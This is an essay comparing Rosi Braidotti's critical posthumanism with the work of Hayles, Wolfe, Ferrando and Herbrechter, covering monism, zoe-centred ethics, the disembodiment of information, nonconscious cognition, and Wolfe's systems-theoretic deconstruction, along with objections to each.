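# Rosi Braidotti among the posthumanists: how her critical posthumanism compares with Hayles, Wolfe, Ferrando and Herbrechter

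## What posthumanism is, and what Braidotti means by it

Posthumanism is a body of work in philosophy and the humanities by writers who doubt that "the human" is a sound starting point for ethics, politics and knowledge. They criticise humanism, the view that the rational, autonomous human being is the measure of value and knowledge. Most also criticise anthropocentrism, the habit of placing the human species above and apart from other beings. Antihumanists prepared the way for posthumanism in the 1960s and 1970s, when French philosophers such as Michel Foucault argued that humanism's "Man" was a historical invention that European thinkers had presented as natural. Many antihumanists, however, did not challenge anthropocentrism. Posthumanists do not aim to leave humans behind. Transhumanists come closer to that aim, since they want to improve or surpass the human body and mind through technology.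 Some posthumanists are also new materialists, who treat matter as active and self-organising.

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles published *How We Became Posthuman* in 1999, and Cary Wolfe, another American literary scholar, published *What Is Posthumanism?* in 2010. Stefan Herbrechter's *Posthumanism: A Critical Analysis* appeared in English in 2013, four years after the German original. The philosopher Francesca Ferrando's *Philosophical Posthumanism* was published in 2019.

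Rosi Braidotti (2013), in *The Posthuman*, comes to the same questions from feminist philosophy and her studies in Paris, where she counts Foucault, Luce Irigaray and Gilles Deleuze among her teachers. Her case against humanism starts with Leonardo da Vinci's Vitruvian Man, the naked figure inside a circle and a square. He is supposed to stand for everyone, yet he is male, white, European and able-bodied. Once he becomes the standard, those who differ from him are treated as worth less. Braidotti calls them the "sexualized, racialized, and naturalized others", meaning women, colonised peoples, and animals together with the earth.

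Braidotti calls herself antihumanist by inclination but admits that this position causes her trouble. Antihumanists keep falling back on humanist ideals (her own favourite is freedom), and she counts emancipation among humanism's most valuable legacies. She also thinks the good parts of humanism are hard to separate from the bad, because individualism breeds egotism and self-determination can turn into domination. Her relation to humanism, she writes, "remains unresolved". She turns to posthumanism to leave the dispute between humanists and antihumanists and build another account of the human subject.

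### Reactive, analytic and critical

Braidotti divides contemporary posthuman thought into a reactive strand, an analytic strand and a critical one, which is her own. Her example of a reactive thinker is the American liberal philosopher Martha Nussbaum. The label is a little odd, since Nussbaum denies that humanism is in crisis, but it refers to how she responds to globalisation and its upheavals. She restates the humanist values of respect for persons and compassion, which she treats as universal and as a cure for nationalism and relativism. Braidotti welcomes Nussbaum's concern with the subject. But she objects that Nussbaum's universalism isn't tied to any location, and that Nussbaum therefore passes over decades of feminist and postcolonial work on how people's location shapes what they see. Braidotti calls the result "paradoxically parochial" because it takes the liberal individual as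 the model for all humanity and leaves no room to experiment with other models of the self. A defender of Nussbaum could answer that the complaint about exclusion itself relies on a universal norm, that everyone ought to count.

The analytic strand comes from science and technology studies, the field that examines how research and devices work in society. The sociologist Nikolas Rose describes new forms of citizenship that arise as people come to understand themselves in biological terms. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that technologies take an active part in moral decisions. Braidotti finds much of this work useful but rejects it as a basis for theory. In her view, Rose borrows the late Foucault's idea of the subject as a process of relations but puts the individual back at the centre by reintroducing a Kantian notion of moral responsibility. She argues that Verbeek combines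 a posthumanist account of technology with a humanist ethics and credits artefacts with moral intentions, whereas she holds that technology is normatively neutral. Her wider, political objection is that scholars in this field explain carefully how the new technologies function but say too little about who gains power from them and who loses it.

Braidotti (2019) objects in *Transversal Posthumanities* that such work is posthumanist in its analysis but neo-humanist in its norms. Her example is health, where experts urge people to monitor their bodies and manage their "life-style" as a personal duty, and questions of power and social justice need never come up.

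Braidotti traces her own critical strand of posthumanism to the French poststructuralists, feminists who distrust universals, the anticolonial writers Aimé Césaire and Frantz Fanon, and environmental thinkers. Some of her allies are awkward for her because they keep humanist values. The race theorist Paul Gilroy defends Enlightenment ideals and blames Europe for betraying them, and the Indian ecofeminist Vandana Shiva wants new universal values. So Braidotti cannot be excluding Nussbaum just for keeping some humanist values. She seems to separate thinkers who begin from the people humanism shut out from those who begin from humanism's norm and extend it.

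### From one substance to a nomadic subject

Her argument starts with monism, the doctrine that mind, body and world are one substance, which she takes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza. René Descartes had divided thinking mind from extended matter, but for Spinoza, as Braidotti reads him, matter is one, free, and driven by a desire to express itself. Hegel and later Marxists thought this useless for politics, because a world without basic oppositions seemed to have no source of conflict. From the late 1960s a group of French readers, including Deleuze, valued Spinoza's monism for its lack of oppositions. If humanism ranks Man above his others by setting him against them, a philosophy that starts without that opposition removes the basis for the ranking. Monism still allows for difference, but treats it as a process of varying in relation to many other things.

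She then supports this old metaphysics with science. She argues that molecular biology has shown that matter organises itself. She calls it autopoietic, from the term the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined for the process by which a living thing produces and maintains itself. In the monist view, matter is also relational, always connected to its surroundings. It counts as "intelligent" because it runs on informational codes, such as genetic ones, and interacts with social, psychic and ecological environments, so intelligence in this thin sense is not unique to humans.

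Biology supports the claim for organisms, but the unity of everything else rests on Spinoza, and Braidotti moves quickly between "matter" and "living matter" without marking the difference. Still, the step is important to her argument because it removes the line between nature and culture. Social constructivists need that line to show that inequalities are made and can be unmade. Simone de Beauvoir's remark that one is not born a woman but becomes one also depends on it. Braidotti admires what the remark achieved, but thinks that science and technology have since blurred the boundary between the given and the made.

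Braidotti uses two Greek words for life: *bios*, the portion traditionally reserved for humans, and *zoe*, the wider life of animals and other non-human beings. She sees zoe as an impersonal force that runs through all species, and she values it in itself. She calls this ethic "zoe-centred egalitarianism". It is easily confused with two things she dislikes. The first is the way biotechnology firms ignore the boundary between species to profit from seeds, cells, animals and human tissue alike. The second is the way defenders of animal rights such as Peter Singer extend to animals a standing once reserved for humans. She calls this compensatory humanism, because it keeps the human as the standard and misses what is particular to animals.

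Braidotti's preferred examples are Dolly, the cloned sheep, and the oncomouse, a patented laboratory mouse bred for cancer research. She treats both as figurations, figures that describe a condition and serve a political purpose. She writes that, as a woman under advanced capitalism, she is closer to these animals than to any idea of an inviolable human species, because women's bodies are also a supply of cells and organs.

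Monism makes Braidotti's egalitarianism easier to hold but does not prove it. Spinoza was a monist, yet in the *Ethics* (1677) he held that people may use animals as they please, since animals differ from them in nature. A monist can believe that everything is made from one substance and still rank some things far above others, so Braidotti's egalitarianism is a further commitment.

If living things are continuous with one another and with their environments, the self has no sharp boundary either. Braidotti calls the subject "nomadic", meaning that it has no single fixed identity, differs within itself, and takes shape through relations with humans, animals, the earth and machines. Despite the name, this subject has strong ties. From feminism she takes the "politics of location", the practice of thinking from a particular body, place and history and answering for it. Europeans, for example,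 have to answer for the colonial past that still shapes their politics. On climate change, she takes up the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty's question of whether it is fair to speak of a common human problem when rich and poor nations have such different carbon footprints.

Braidotti keeps the idea of the subject, for reasons she had given at length in *The Posthuman*. The French sociologist Bruno Latour, as she reads him, does without it in describing networks of human and non-human actors. She argues that norms, belonging and government all presuppose someone they bind, and that without a subject these questions scatter across separate disciplines. She also wants room for desire and imagination, which she thinks no account of present-day culture can omit. And she notes that feminists and race theorists are wary of dismantling a status their own groups never fully had. At minimum, she wants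 a subject position that can be "the site for political and ethical accountability". Her argument shows that politics needs someone to bear responsibility, but an ordinary human citizen, suitably aware of her dependence on other things, might be enough.

### The company she keeps

*The Posthuman* opens with a definition of the human that Braidotti quotes from Wolfe. In it, the human of the Enlightenment is Descartes's thinking subject, Kant's community of reasonable beings or, in sociological terms, the citizen, rights-holder and property-owner. Some thirty pages later, Braidotti expresses respect for Wolfe's deconstructive work but finds its linguistic frame too narrow. She also attributes to Wolfe a "distinctly trans-humanist faith" in human enhancement, citing the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

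Braidotti later dropped that reading. In a note to *Cztery tezy na temat feminizmu po człowieku*, the Polish translation of her 2017 essay "Four Theses on Posthuman Feminism", Braidotti (2019) names Wolfe, Herbrechter and herself as critical posthumanists and sets them against transhumanists such as Bostrom. The later grouping is sounder, since Wolfe's own book treats transhumanism as humanism intensified. She separates the two groups because transhumanists would rebuild the brain with computer interfaces but keep the Enlightenment's faith in reason, progress and universal morals. She finds the same mixture of new analysis and old norms in science and technology studies.

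In *Posthuman Critical Theory*, Braidotti (2016) accuses Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, of reducing the person to a brain to be upgraded. She describes its project on superintelligence as a case for human enhancement through brain–computer interfaces, the "next necessary evolutionary step for humanity". This describes Bostrom poorly, since his *Superintelligence* (2014) is mainly a warning about machines and doubts that such interfaces are a likely route. Her objection to the reductive picture of the person does not depend on whether Bostrom holds it.

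By 2019 Braidotti's vocabulary had changed. In *The Posthuman*, she critiques humanism and anthropocentrism in separate chapters. In *Transversal Posthumanities*, she defines the posthuman condition as the convergence of these two critiques and places it between a technological revolution and a mass extinction. She also now often writes "zoe/geo/techno" instead of "zoe", adding the earth and technology to life. She is still a monist and still insists on a subject.

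### Susen's objections

In *Reflections on the (Post-)Human Condition* (2022), the sociologist Simon Susen draws heavily on Braidotti's *Posthuman Knowledge* (2019). He credits her with a powerful framework for thinking about exclusion, engagement and empathy, but he also makes many criticisms.

Susen asks why a poststructuralist like Braidotti should hold on to "the subject", and he finds a hidden essentialism in her version of it. He argues that calling subjects malleable, contingent and above all relational amounts to saying what being human consists in. But Braidotti is more open about this than he supposes. In 2013 she denied that her posthuman subject is anti-foundationalist, and in 2016 she called posthuman research "neo-foundationalist". Susen also weakens his argument by adding that every living thing is a "work-in-progress", since a trait shared by all life can hardly be the essence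 of the human. That leaves an essentialism about life, which Braidotti would have to defend on Spinozist grounds.

Susen finds Braidotti's "we" both vague and presumptuous. If it includes seeds, cells and machines, then "subject" refers to everything and nothing. If it means humans, they are not all becoming posthuman, since class, ethnicity, gender, age and ability divide them. Braidotti can answer the charge of presumption. In *The Posthuman* she asks who the "we" of a threatened humanity is, and in 2016 she wrote that people are not human "in the same way or to the same extent". The charge of vagueness is harder to answer, because she describes the "we" as an assemblage that forms through shared practice but offers no test for who or what belongs to it.

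Susen's most serious charge is "species relativism". He says Braidotti neglects what distinguishes humans, such as language, self-awareness, morality and reason, and so risks putting human rights on the same level as the supposed rights of any other being. He claims that no account of moral agency can do without distinctively human faculties, though he does not defend human supremacy. Braidotti's best answer is in *Transversal Posthumanities*, where she writes of her account of subjects, "This is no relativism", and acknowledges the "respective degrees of ability and creativity of all organisms". Her idea of equality thus allows for unequal powers. She had also written in 2013 that the environmental crisis places a special burden of responsibility on humans, who caused it. But a duty that falls on only one species presupposes that its members can understand and accept it, which is close to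 what Susen wanted her to admit. She also gives no rule for cases where human and animal interests conflict.

Susen also accuses Braidotti of attacking straw men, because hardly any scholar now believes that history has a fixed goal or that disciplines should stay pure. She could answer that transhumanists believe in such a goal, but her portrait of them is not reliable enough to support this. He adds that an opponent of binaries should not divide science into a "major" kind, which seeks stable laws and serves established powers, and a "minor" or "nomad" kind, which follows change and sides with minorities. Braidotti can fairly reply that she finds both patterns within the same fields, the environmental and the digital humanities, and compares them to two sides of a coin, though she clearly prefers the minor kind.

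Finally, he doubts that anyone can combine humanism with antihumanism. Humanists believe that the human species has defining traits, a belief that antihumanists regard as an illusion. Braidotti could keep humanist ideals such as freedom and solidarity while giving up the picture of the person as a sovereign individual, and several passages in *The Posthuman* suggest that she wants to. But she also says there that she finds it impossible, "both intellectually and ethically", to disengage humanism's good elements from its bad ones, and if so, she cannot separate the ideals from the picture.

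## Hayles on information, bodies and thinking machines

Braidotti argues from a metaphysics, while Hayles, who has degrees in chemistry and English, argues from the history of science. Hayles's *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) begins with a passage from *Mind Children* (1988) by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec imagines a robot surgeon that strips away a patient's brain layer by layer, reads the information in each layer and copies it into a computer. At the end the skull is empty, and the patient wakes up in the machine with the same consciousness. In *Posthuman Pleasures*, a review of Hayles's book, Weiss explains that Moravec thinks the patient survives because he takes a person to be the pattern and process in the head, and the machinery underneath to be incidental. Hayles calls the scenario a nightmare, and she wanted to know how someone of Moravec's obvious intelligence could believe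 it.

Hayles traces the belief to the imitation game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A questioner exchanges typed messages with two hidden parties and must tell the man from the woman or, in the better-known version, the human from the machine. Because the questioner sees only text, the game excludes bodies from the start and treats intelligence as a matter of handling symbols. Hayles overstates Turing's claim when she says that for him a successful machine would prove that machines can think. He offered the game as a replacement for the question of whether they can, which he found too vague to discuss. But he did count it an advantage that the game separates physical from intellectual capacities, and Hayles objects to this separation.

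Hayles thinks the version with the man and the woman matters, though Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges had dismissed it as a red herring. In her view, it shows that the game already separates the body at the keyboard from the body that a reader infers from the words, and that only technology connects the two.

Hayles uses "the posthuman" to mean a point of view, which even a person with no implants can hold. She lists four assumptions behind it. The first is that informational pattern matters more than the material that carries it, so that having a biological body is an accident of history. The second is that consciousness evolved late and is a minor part of what goes on in the mind. The third is that the body is the first prosthesis a person learns to use, and that other prostheses can extend or replace it. The fourth, which she considers the most important, is that human beings can join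 seamlessly with intelligent machines.

She agrees that the conscious mind was never fully in control, and she welcomes the idea that people and devices think together. She objects to the first assumption on the list and to the word "seamlessly". She also denies that Moravec has broken with humanism. The liberal self was a mind that owned its body much as people own property. When Moravec's patient chooses to move into a computer, that same self acquires immortality as one more possession.

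### How information lost its body

Hayles divides the history of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, into three waves. The central idea of the first, from 1945 to 1960, was homeostasis, the way a system uses feedback to keep itself steady, as a body does when it sweats. The second, from about 1960 to 1980, centred on reflexivity, which makes the observer part of the system being observed. It led to Maturana and Varela's theory of autopoiesis, in which an organism perceives only what its own organisation allows. The third, from 1980 to the time Hayles was writing, centred on virtuality, the perception that patterns of information run through all material things. Researchers in artificial life wrote programs that evolved in ways nobody had planned, and some held that the programs were alive. Hayles observes that this view makes sense if one already thinks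 of the universe as made of information.

The most important step for her argument came in the first wave, when the mathematicians Claude Shannon and Norbert Wiener defined information as a measure of choice among possible messages. Hayles adapts an example from Wiener in which a gambler uses only yes-or-no signals to tell a bookmaker which of thirty-two horses to back. Each signal halves the field, so five are enough (log₂ 32 = 5). When some messages are more likely than others, a message with probability *p* carries −log *p* units of information, so rarer messages carry more. The average information per message from a source is −Σ *p* log *p*, summed over all the messages it might send.

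Shannon and Wiener deliberately left the meaning of a message out of these formulas because meaning changes with the setting, and they wanted a quantity that stayed the same. "It's raining" is news to someone in a windowless office and a joke to someone standing in the rain, but an engineer needs the same figure for both. Hayles calls leaving meaning out a sensible decision for engineers. Shannon told colleagues at the Macy conferences, where the first cyberneticians worked out their ideas, that he saw no close connection between his concept of information and the study of how groups communicate.

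At the same meetings, the British researcher Donald MacKay proposed a rival definition. He argued that a theory of information should also cover how a receiver is to take a message, measured by the change the message makes in the receiver's mind. If a joke falls flat and the speaker adds "That's a joke", those words tell the listener how to take the earlier remark. MacKay's version needed a body, or at least a particular receiver in a particular situation. It also needed a way to measure states of mind, which nobody had, and an observer to do the measuring, whose own mind would change in turn. American engineers adopted Shannon's version. In 1968 Nicolas Tzannes, an information theorist working for the US government, was still trying to make MacKay's workable. He explained that Shannon and Wiener define information by what it is, while MacKay defines it by what it does.

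This is why Hayles says that the disembodiment of information was neither arbitrary nor inevitable. Her argument is good, but it is weaker for the theory of communication channels than for what people later made of that theory. Any useful theory of telephone lines would probably have had to ignore what callers were talking about. Moravec and others made a free choice when they later treated a quantity built for telephone lines as if it captured human thought.

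But history alone cannot show that Moravec is wrong, since a belief that arose by chance may still be true. Moravec can agree with Hayles that information always needs a medium, because the computer provides one for his patient's mind. Hayles needs the stronger claim that the particular medium affects the mind, and she argues for it only in her conclusion. She says there that the human body is the product of a long evolutionary history that affects behaviour "at every level of thought and action", and that intelligent machines do not share that history. This is a reason to expect an uploaded mind to change. But a defender of uploading could propose simulating the rest of the body too, and Hayles's historical chapters do not answer this proposal.

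### An objection in common

Braidotti takes up this critique in her discussion of machines, where she quotes Hayles's question about what "gendered bodies have to do with the erasure of embodiment" and the merging of human and machine intelligence. She wants people to respect their dependence on technology without "contempt for the flesh" or the transhumanist dream of escaping a finite body. She argues that biotechnology now reduces bodies to their "informational substrate". People once read sex and race from visible anatomy, but the markers of difference now lie in cells and genetic codes, and the inequalities of power remain. Here she goes further than Hayles. In *Pernicious Couplings and Living in the Splice*, a review of *How We Became Posthuman*, Murphy complains that Hayles brings embodiment back into the discussion but says little about the gender or race of bodies.

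Braidotti's position is also awkward, because she does not believe that minds can exist without bodies but takes some of her vocabulary from people who do. She calls living matter intelligent partly because it runs on informational codes. Hayles finds that much writing on molecular biology treats information as the essential code that the body expresses, and she sees a kinship between this habit and Moravec's thinking. Braidotti also describes electronic machines as "quite immaterial", mere plastic boxes and metal wires that convey information. Plastic and metal are materials, and Hayles argues that people came to think of information as bodiless by overlooking such things.

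Wolfe (2010), in *What Is Posthumanism?*, says that Hayles "rightly criticizes" fantasies of disembodiment and autonomy, but he won't call them posthuman because he regards them as an inheritance from humanism. He describes his own position as "not posthuman but rather posthumanist", meaning that it comes after humanism without leaving the embodied human behind. The dispute is partly verbal, because Hayles uses "posthuman" both for Moravec's vision, which she finds nightmarish, and for the embodied alternative she hopes for.

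Wolfe's more substantial complaint, as Sacasas reports it in *Cary Wolfe, What is Posthumanism?*, is that Hayles opposes humanism from within a humanist way of writing history. David Cecchetto reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *N. Katherine Hayles and Humanist Technological Posthumanism*, a chapter of *Humanesis* (2013). He argues that she ends up restoring the humanist ethics she set out to leave. Sacasas wishes Wolfe had answered Hayles's warning that the later systems theory Wolfe relies on can itself encourage a disembodied view of information.

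Ferrando objects that uploading revives the old dualism of mind and body. In *Critical Posthumanism*, Herbrechter (2024) repeats his earlier definition of the field as an attempt to think the "end of the human" without falling for new forms of transcendence. Leaving the body for a computer would be one such form.

### Bees, glaciers and new materialists

Hayles and Braidotti agree up to this point, but they disagree over whether a theory of active matter needs a separate account of cognition. In *My Mother Was a Computer* (2005), Hayles kept her commitment to embodiment while looking for something subtler than a "binary view" of it. This led her to distinguish thinking from cognition. In *Cognition Everywhere*, Hayles (2014) reserves "thinking" for conscious beings and uses "cognition" for a much wider range of activity that doesn't require consciousness. One of her examples is bees building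 a comb. Each bee moves in a circle and spits wax, and the lines of wax press against one another to form hexagons. No bee has planned a hexagon, yet the whole has what she calls an "intention toward", a purpose that the wax by itself lacks.

Hayles's contrasting example is a glacier. It can't choose a shady valley over a sunny one, it produces almost nothing new as it slides, and anyone who knows the forces on it can calculate its path. The last reason is weaker than the others, because one can also calculate what a simple computer program will do, and Hayles counts computers as cognitive. Her distinction must therefore depend on choice, or at least on a capacity to adapt.

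Even then, the distinction is hard to maintain. In the same essay, Hayles borrows the Polish writer Stanisław Lem's idea of a fast stream that carries rocks through a series of sieves until the rocks that get through match the momentum of some other system. She treats this as cognitive modelling without consciousness, but the stream has no more choice than the glacier, so the difference presumably lies with whoever places the sieves. Hayles concedes that the distinction may not always be clear-cut.

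In *Unthought* (2017), Hayles defines cognition as a process that interprets information in contexts that connect it with meaning. Anything that does this is a cognizer, including plants, microorganisms and some technical systems. Stones and hurricanes are not cognizers, however much they can do. This is a change from three years earlier, when she wrote that for nonconscious cognition "meaning has no meaning". The definition also revives MacKay's view that information depends on what a receiver in a particular situation makes of it. Hayles can therefore put information at the centre of her theory without returning to Shannon's bodiless quantity.

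In the third chapter of *Unthought*, Hayles uses this definition to criticize the new materialists. Sampson (2020) summarizes her case in *Affect, Cognition and the Neurosciences* before answering it. Hayles welcomes the new materialists' work, comparing it to "bursts of oxygen to a fatigued brain" after decades in which the humanities focused mainly on language. But she finds consciousness and cognition conspicuously missing from it. If new materialists leave out cognition, she argues, they also leave out one of the most remarkable things matter does, which is to build the structures that give rise to cognition. She adds that they use the word "force" carelessly, because different mechanisms move a quantum particle, a bacterium and a political movement, and using one word for all of them explains little.

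The passage on force criticizes Elizabeth Grosz, an Australian feminist philosopher who, like Braidotti, draws on Deleuze. The complaint is not about Braidotti, but it fits some of her sentences. Braidotti writes that machines "capture and process forces and energies", and that her politics traces connections among "material and symbolic, concrete and discursive, lines or forces". She does not explain how a symbolic force resembles a material one.

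The charge of leaving out cognition applies less well to Braidotti, who writes of "intelligent flesh and an embodied mind". She has nearly the opposite problem, because she finds intelligence in so much of matter that the word no longer distinguishes, for example, a bee from wax.

Sampson, who acknowledges working in the new materialist tradition, denies that it ignores consciousness. He quotes Melissa Gregg and Gregory Seigworth, the editors of a standard collection on affect theory, who say that affect and cognition "are never fully separable". He also quotes the geographer Nigel Thrift, who warns that it is dangerous to "make too little of cognition". According to Sampson, these writers hold that conscious thought arrives after the body has begun to respond, and that businesses can steer it before the person notices. This is a fair answer for the theorists he cites, but it does not defend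 Grosz or Braidotti, whom he does not discuss.

He then criticizes Hayles's own theory. She claims to have left the computer model of the mind behind, he says, but her distinction between cognizers and everything else still depends on flows of information and the ability to process them. In his view, she has replaced a humanities centred on the human being with one centred on the neuron, and then looked for "neuron-like tendencies" in plants and software. Because humans have released forces in the climate that they can't control, he would rather include storms in a shared process of making sense.

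The point about information is the stronger one, although Hayles's appeal to context and meaning answers much of it. The ethical proposal is harder to accept. Hayles gives the example of a tsunami, which cannot choose to strike a cliff instead of a crowded beach. People on that beach have good reason to study the wave, but it makes no sense to hold it accountable, as they may well hold those who decided where to build. Braidotti wants accountable subjects, so she needs this distinction between things that can choose and things that cannot as much as Hayles does. Sampson himself accepts that Hayles's criticisms of the new materialists' language may be legitimate.

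### Machines that organise themselves and machines that interpret

The same difference shapes what each of them says about technology. Braidotti describes a "becoming-machine", a phrase from Deleuze and his co-author, the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. It means a playful relation to technology, regardless of what a device is for, in which a person's capacities grow through ties with machines as well as with other people and animals. She does not want to romanticise the result. Her cyborgs include jet pilots and athletes, but also the underpaid digital workers who keep the global economy running and get little use of its technology.

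The theory behind the phrase comes from Guattari. Varela had reserved autopoiesis for living organisms and contrasted them with allopoietic systems, which produce something other than themselves, as a car factory produces cars. Guattari extended autopoiesis to machines, arguing that they develop through generations, contain unrealised possibilities, and relate to one another as well as to people. Braidotti follows him and concludes that machines are "both intelligent and generative". Given her objection to Verbeek, she must mean the thin kind of intelligence that she also finds in cells.

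Hayles asks whether a machine interprets anything. Her first answer, in 1999, drew on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, who imagined himself in a closed room, matching Chinese characters using a rule book. People outside take his replies for those of a Chinese speaker, though he understands no Chinese, and Searle concluded that a computer understands nothing either. Hayles prefers the reading of the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who studied how crews and instruments together navigate large ships. On this reading, the whole room knows Chinese, and modern people are in Searle's position whenever they rely on devices that know more than they do. Searle had already replied to this kind of argument that he could memorise the rule book, do everything in his head and still not understand a word. In *Bacteria to AI* (2025), Hayles goes further and argues that some AI systems make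 meaning in their own right.

Different evidence bears on the two positions. In Varela's strict sense, a self-organising machine would have to make and replace its own parts. A governor keeps a steam engine at a constant speed but doesn't make new pistons. A data centre can restart failed programs and cool itself, but its chips come from other people's factories. Automated plants that built, powered and repaired the machines running them would come much closer. In Guattari's looser sense, the system already includes the people and factories, and its development over generations is enough. The history of almost any technology would then confirm the claim, and it is hard to think of a finding that would count against it.

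An experimenter could run Hayles's test by keeping the signal the same and changing the situation. If told that it is raining, a system that interprets should respond differently when its user is about to go out than when the user has just come in soaked. It should also cope with situations it has not met before. Researchers could then look inside the system for the states that represent the situation, alter them, and see whether the response changes as predicted. Success would not satisfy Searle, who thinks that correct behaviour is never enough for understanding. But a system could fail the test, which makes Hayles's claim about machines easier to check than Braidotti's.

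The two standards also classify some things differently. A bacterium meets both, because it rebuilds itself and responds to chemical signals according to its condition. A hurricane is self-organising in the loose sense, because it draws in the warm air that keeps it going, but it doesn't interpret anything. A language model might pass Hayles's test even though people make every component it runs on.

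## Wolfe and Herbrechter on method: deconstruction and systems theory against a philosophy of life

Hayles and Braidotti disagree about what bacteria, storms and machines are. Wolfe thinks a critic of humanism must first work out how to think about such things without bringing the humanist thinker back in. In an essay introducing *What Is Posthumanism?*, he warns that it is "perfectly possible to 'do' posthumanism in a thoroughly humanist way".

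Animal rights philosophy is one of Wolfe's main examples. The American philosopher Tom Regan argued that many animals have rights because, like people, they have beliefs, desires and a life that can go well or badly for them. Wolfe also wants to protect animals, and he shares many of humanism's aims, but he objects that this kind of argument bases animals' moral standing on their resemblance to us. It extends moral standing to more beings but leaves unchanged the idea of the human who decides which beings count. Wolfe finds the same fault in some writing on disability.

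Wolfe turns the point into a scheme, which Cecchetto (2010) sets out in *Derrida and Luhmann in a Theatre of Posthumanism*. The scheme classifies thinkers by how they reason and by where they stand on humans and other beings. Regan is a humanist posthumanist, because he takes animals seriously but reasons as a humanist. The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek is the reverse, because he dismantles the idea of a rational self but still insists on a gulf between human and animal. Wolfe wants to be posthumanist in both respects, though he allows that other positions suit other occasions.

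He grades artists in the same way. In *Man Saved by Wolfe*, Badmington (2010) recounts Wolfe's comparison of Sue Coe, who draws slaughterhouses, with Eduardo Kac, best known for a rabbit that glowed green under blue light. Coe's theme is the suffering of animals, but Wolfe calls her method humanist because she assumes a viewer who can, in principle, see everything. He prefers Kac, who unsettles the viewer's trust in sight. Wolfe is judging how a work treats its viewer. Anyone who cares mainly about slaughterhouses may find this ranking perverse, since a picture that does badly by that measure can still turn people against eating meat.

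Braidotti makes much the same complaint about Verbeek, who combines a new account of technology with an old ethics. She and Wolfe see the same problem but disagree about how to solve it.

### Every observer has a blind spot

Wolfe's solution combines two thinkers. He takes deconstruction from Jacques Derrida. It is a way of reading that looks for pairs of terms in which a writer ranks one above the other, and shows that the higher term depends on the lower. For example, philosophers have often ranked speech above writing because a speaker is present to mean what he says, while writing is read in its author's absence. But a spoken word only counts as a word if other people can repeat it after the speaker has gone. Speech must therefore also be able to work in the speaker's absence, which is the feature that supposedly made writing inferior.

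In *Of Grammatology* (1967), Derrida extends "writing" to cover the genetic program in a cell and the program in a computer. Wolfe strongly emphasizes this step. In the passage that Badmington quotes, he follows Derrida in arguing that anyone who talks of programs can no longer rely on the usual distinctions between humans and other living things, such as instinct versus intelligence or having speech versus lacking it.

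The other thinker is the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who developed a general theory of systems. For Luhmann, to observe is to draw a distinction and mark one side of it, so a court can observe, just as a person can. A court sorts what comes before it into legal and illegal. It cannot apply that distinction to itself, because the law cannot settle whether it is legal to divide the world into legal and illegal. A sociologist watching the court can see what it is doing, but she needs a distinction of her own, perhaps between fair and unfair, and she cannot examine it while she is using it. Another observer could examine her distinction but would have a blind spot too.

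Wolfe needs both Derrida and Luhmann because they stress different things. According to Cecchetto, he uses Derrida to show that no sign has a finally settled meaning, and Luhmann to add that "systems must decide" anyway. A court, for example, has to give a verdict even though the distinction between legal and illegal has no ultimate ground. Wolfe follows Luhmann in calling systems theory the reconstruction of deconstruction, since it explains how order comes about when nothing guarantees it.

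On Luhmann's account, a humanist who suspects himself of prejudice can't find his blind spot by looking inward and trying to reason better, because he would be looking with the distinction he needs to examine. Human reason becomes one limited way of observing among others, and a bat or a dog is no longer an inferior version of a person. Wolfe therefore keeps and multiplies the differences between species, whereas Braidotti prefers to speak of a continuum.

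Luhmann admitted that his systems theory applies to itself, since its own distinction between a system and its environment must have a blind spot too. This makes it awkward for Wolfe to say that humanists are simply wrong. He does say that their sharp line between humans and all other life contradicts current science, and he can defend this as a judgement made within science, but not as a view from outside every system.

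### Herbrechter's discourse and figure

Herbrechter also starts from Derrida, but he spends more time on films, novels and the promises of technology companies than on systems. *(Un)Learning to Be Human* (Herbrechter, 2024) traces his approach to a group of doctoral researchers who met in Cardiff around 1996 to read *The Inhuman* by the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard. Badmington, a member of the group, edited a reader in 2000 that presented posthumanism as the ongoing deconstruction of humanism. Herbrechter has kept to that definition since his German book of 2009.

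Herbrechter distinguishes two readings of the word "posthumanism". If the stress falls on "posthuman", it means talk about a being who comes after the human, and if it falls on "humanism", it means a discourse that comes after humanism and examines it. He uses "discourse" roughly in Foucault's sense, for the whole body of statements through which people produce knowledge of a subject. To show roughly how fast this discourse grew, Herbrechter (2016) notes in *Kritischer Posthumanismus* that a standard database of literary scholarship had 5 entries containing some form of the word "posthuman" up to 1990 and more than 700 by 2016.

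The posthuman, by contrast, is a figure, like the cyborg or the zombie. Herbrechter's most recent statement of the position, *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism* (2026), describes such figures as projections of human desires and anxieties. This allows him to study what people say about posthumans without believing that posthumans exist. In *Recent Approaches in the Posthuman Turn*, Ağın Dönmez (2016) reports Herbrechter's reading of the *Matrix* films, whose hero, Neo, is neither human nor inhuman and gradually turns into something like a god. Herbrechter finds such parables troubling because he thinks science fiction often opens up a radical possibility and then withdraws it by the end of the story.

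Herbrechter calls the deconstruction of humanism ongoing because he doubts that anyone can finish it. He thinks humanism keeps reinventing itself because the wish behind it, to make the human great, doesn't go away. He compares the work to psychoanalysis of the whole species, in which people go back over what humanists repressed instead of simply declaring the past over.

### Why Braidotti leaves deconstruction behind

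Braidotti does not want to devote her career to psychoanalysis. She writes that the posthuman subject is not "deconstructivist", because it is "not linguistically framed".

Braidotti's main target is the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. In his theory, a child becomes a subject by entering the symbolic order, a system of signs that existed before the child and can never give it the recognition it wants, so lack is built into the self. Braidotti thinks this theory wrongly gives all power to a single master. She holds that power acts on people in many temporary ways, and that they can resist it in as many. She also thinks the theory is out of date, and compares the symbolic order to a Polaroid of family life in a world that has since changed. She replaces desire as lack with desire as plenitude, which moves people to make things and form ties.

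Braidotti is also impatient with work that only criticizes. Derrida's followers dwell on how hard it is to leave humanism. One of them, Peterson, argues that people who announce the end of humanism show a very humanist faith in the human will, as if they could end it by deciding to. Braidotti quotes this remark without refuting it, and she comes close to the same point herself when she has trouble separating humanism's good elements from its bad ones. She then says she prefers "a more materialist route". She writes that there is "nothing to say, but everything to do" about life.

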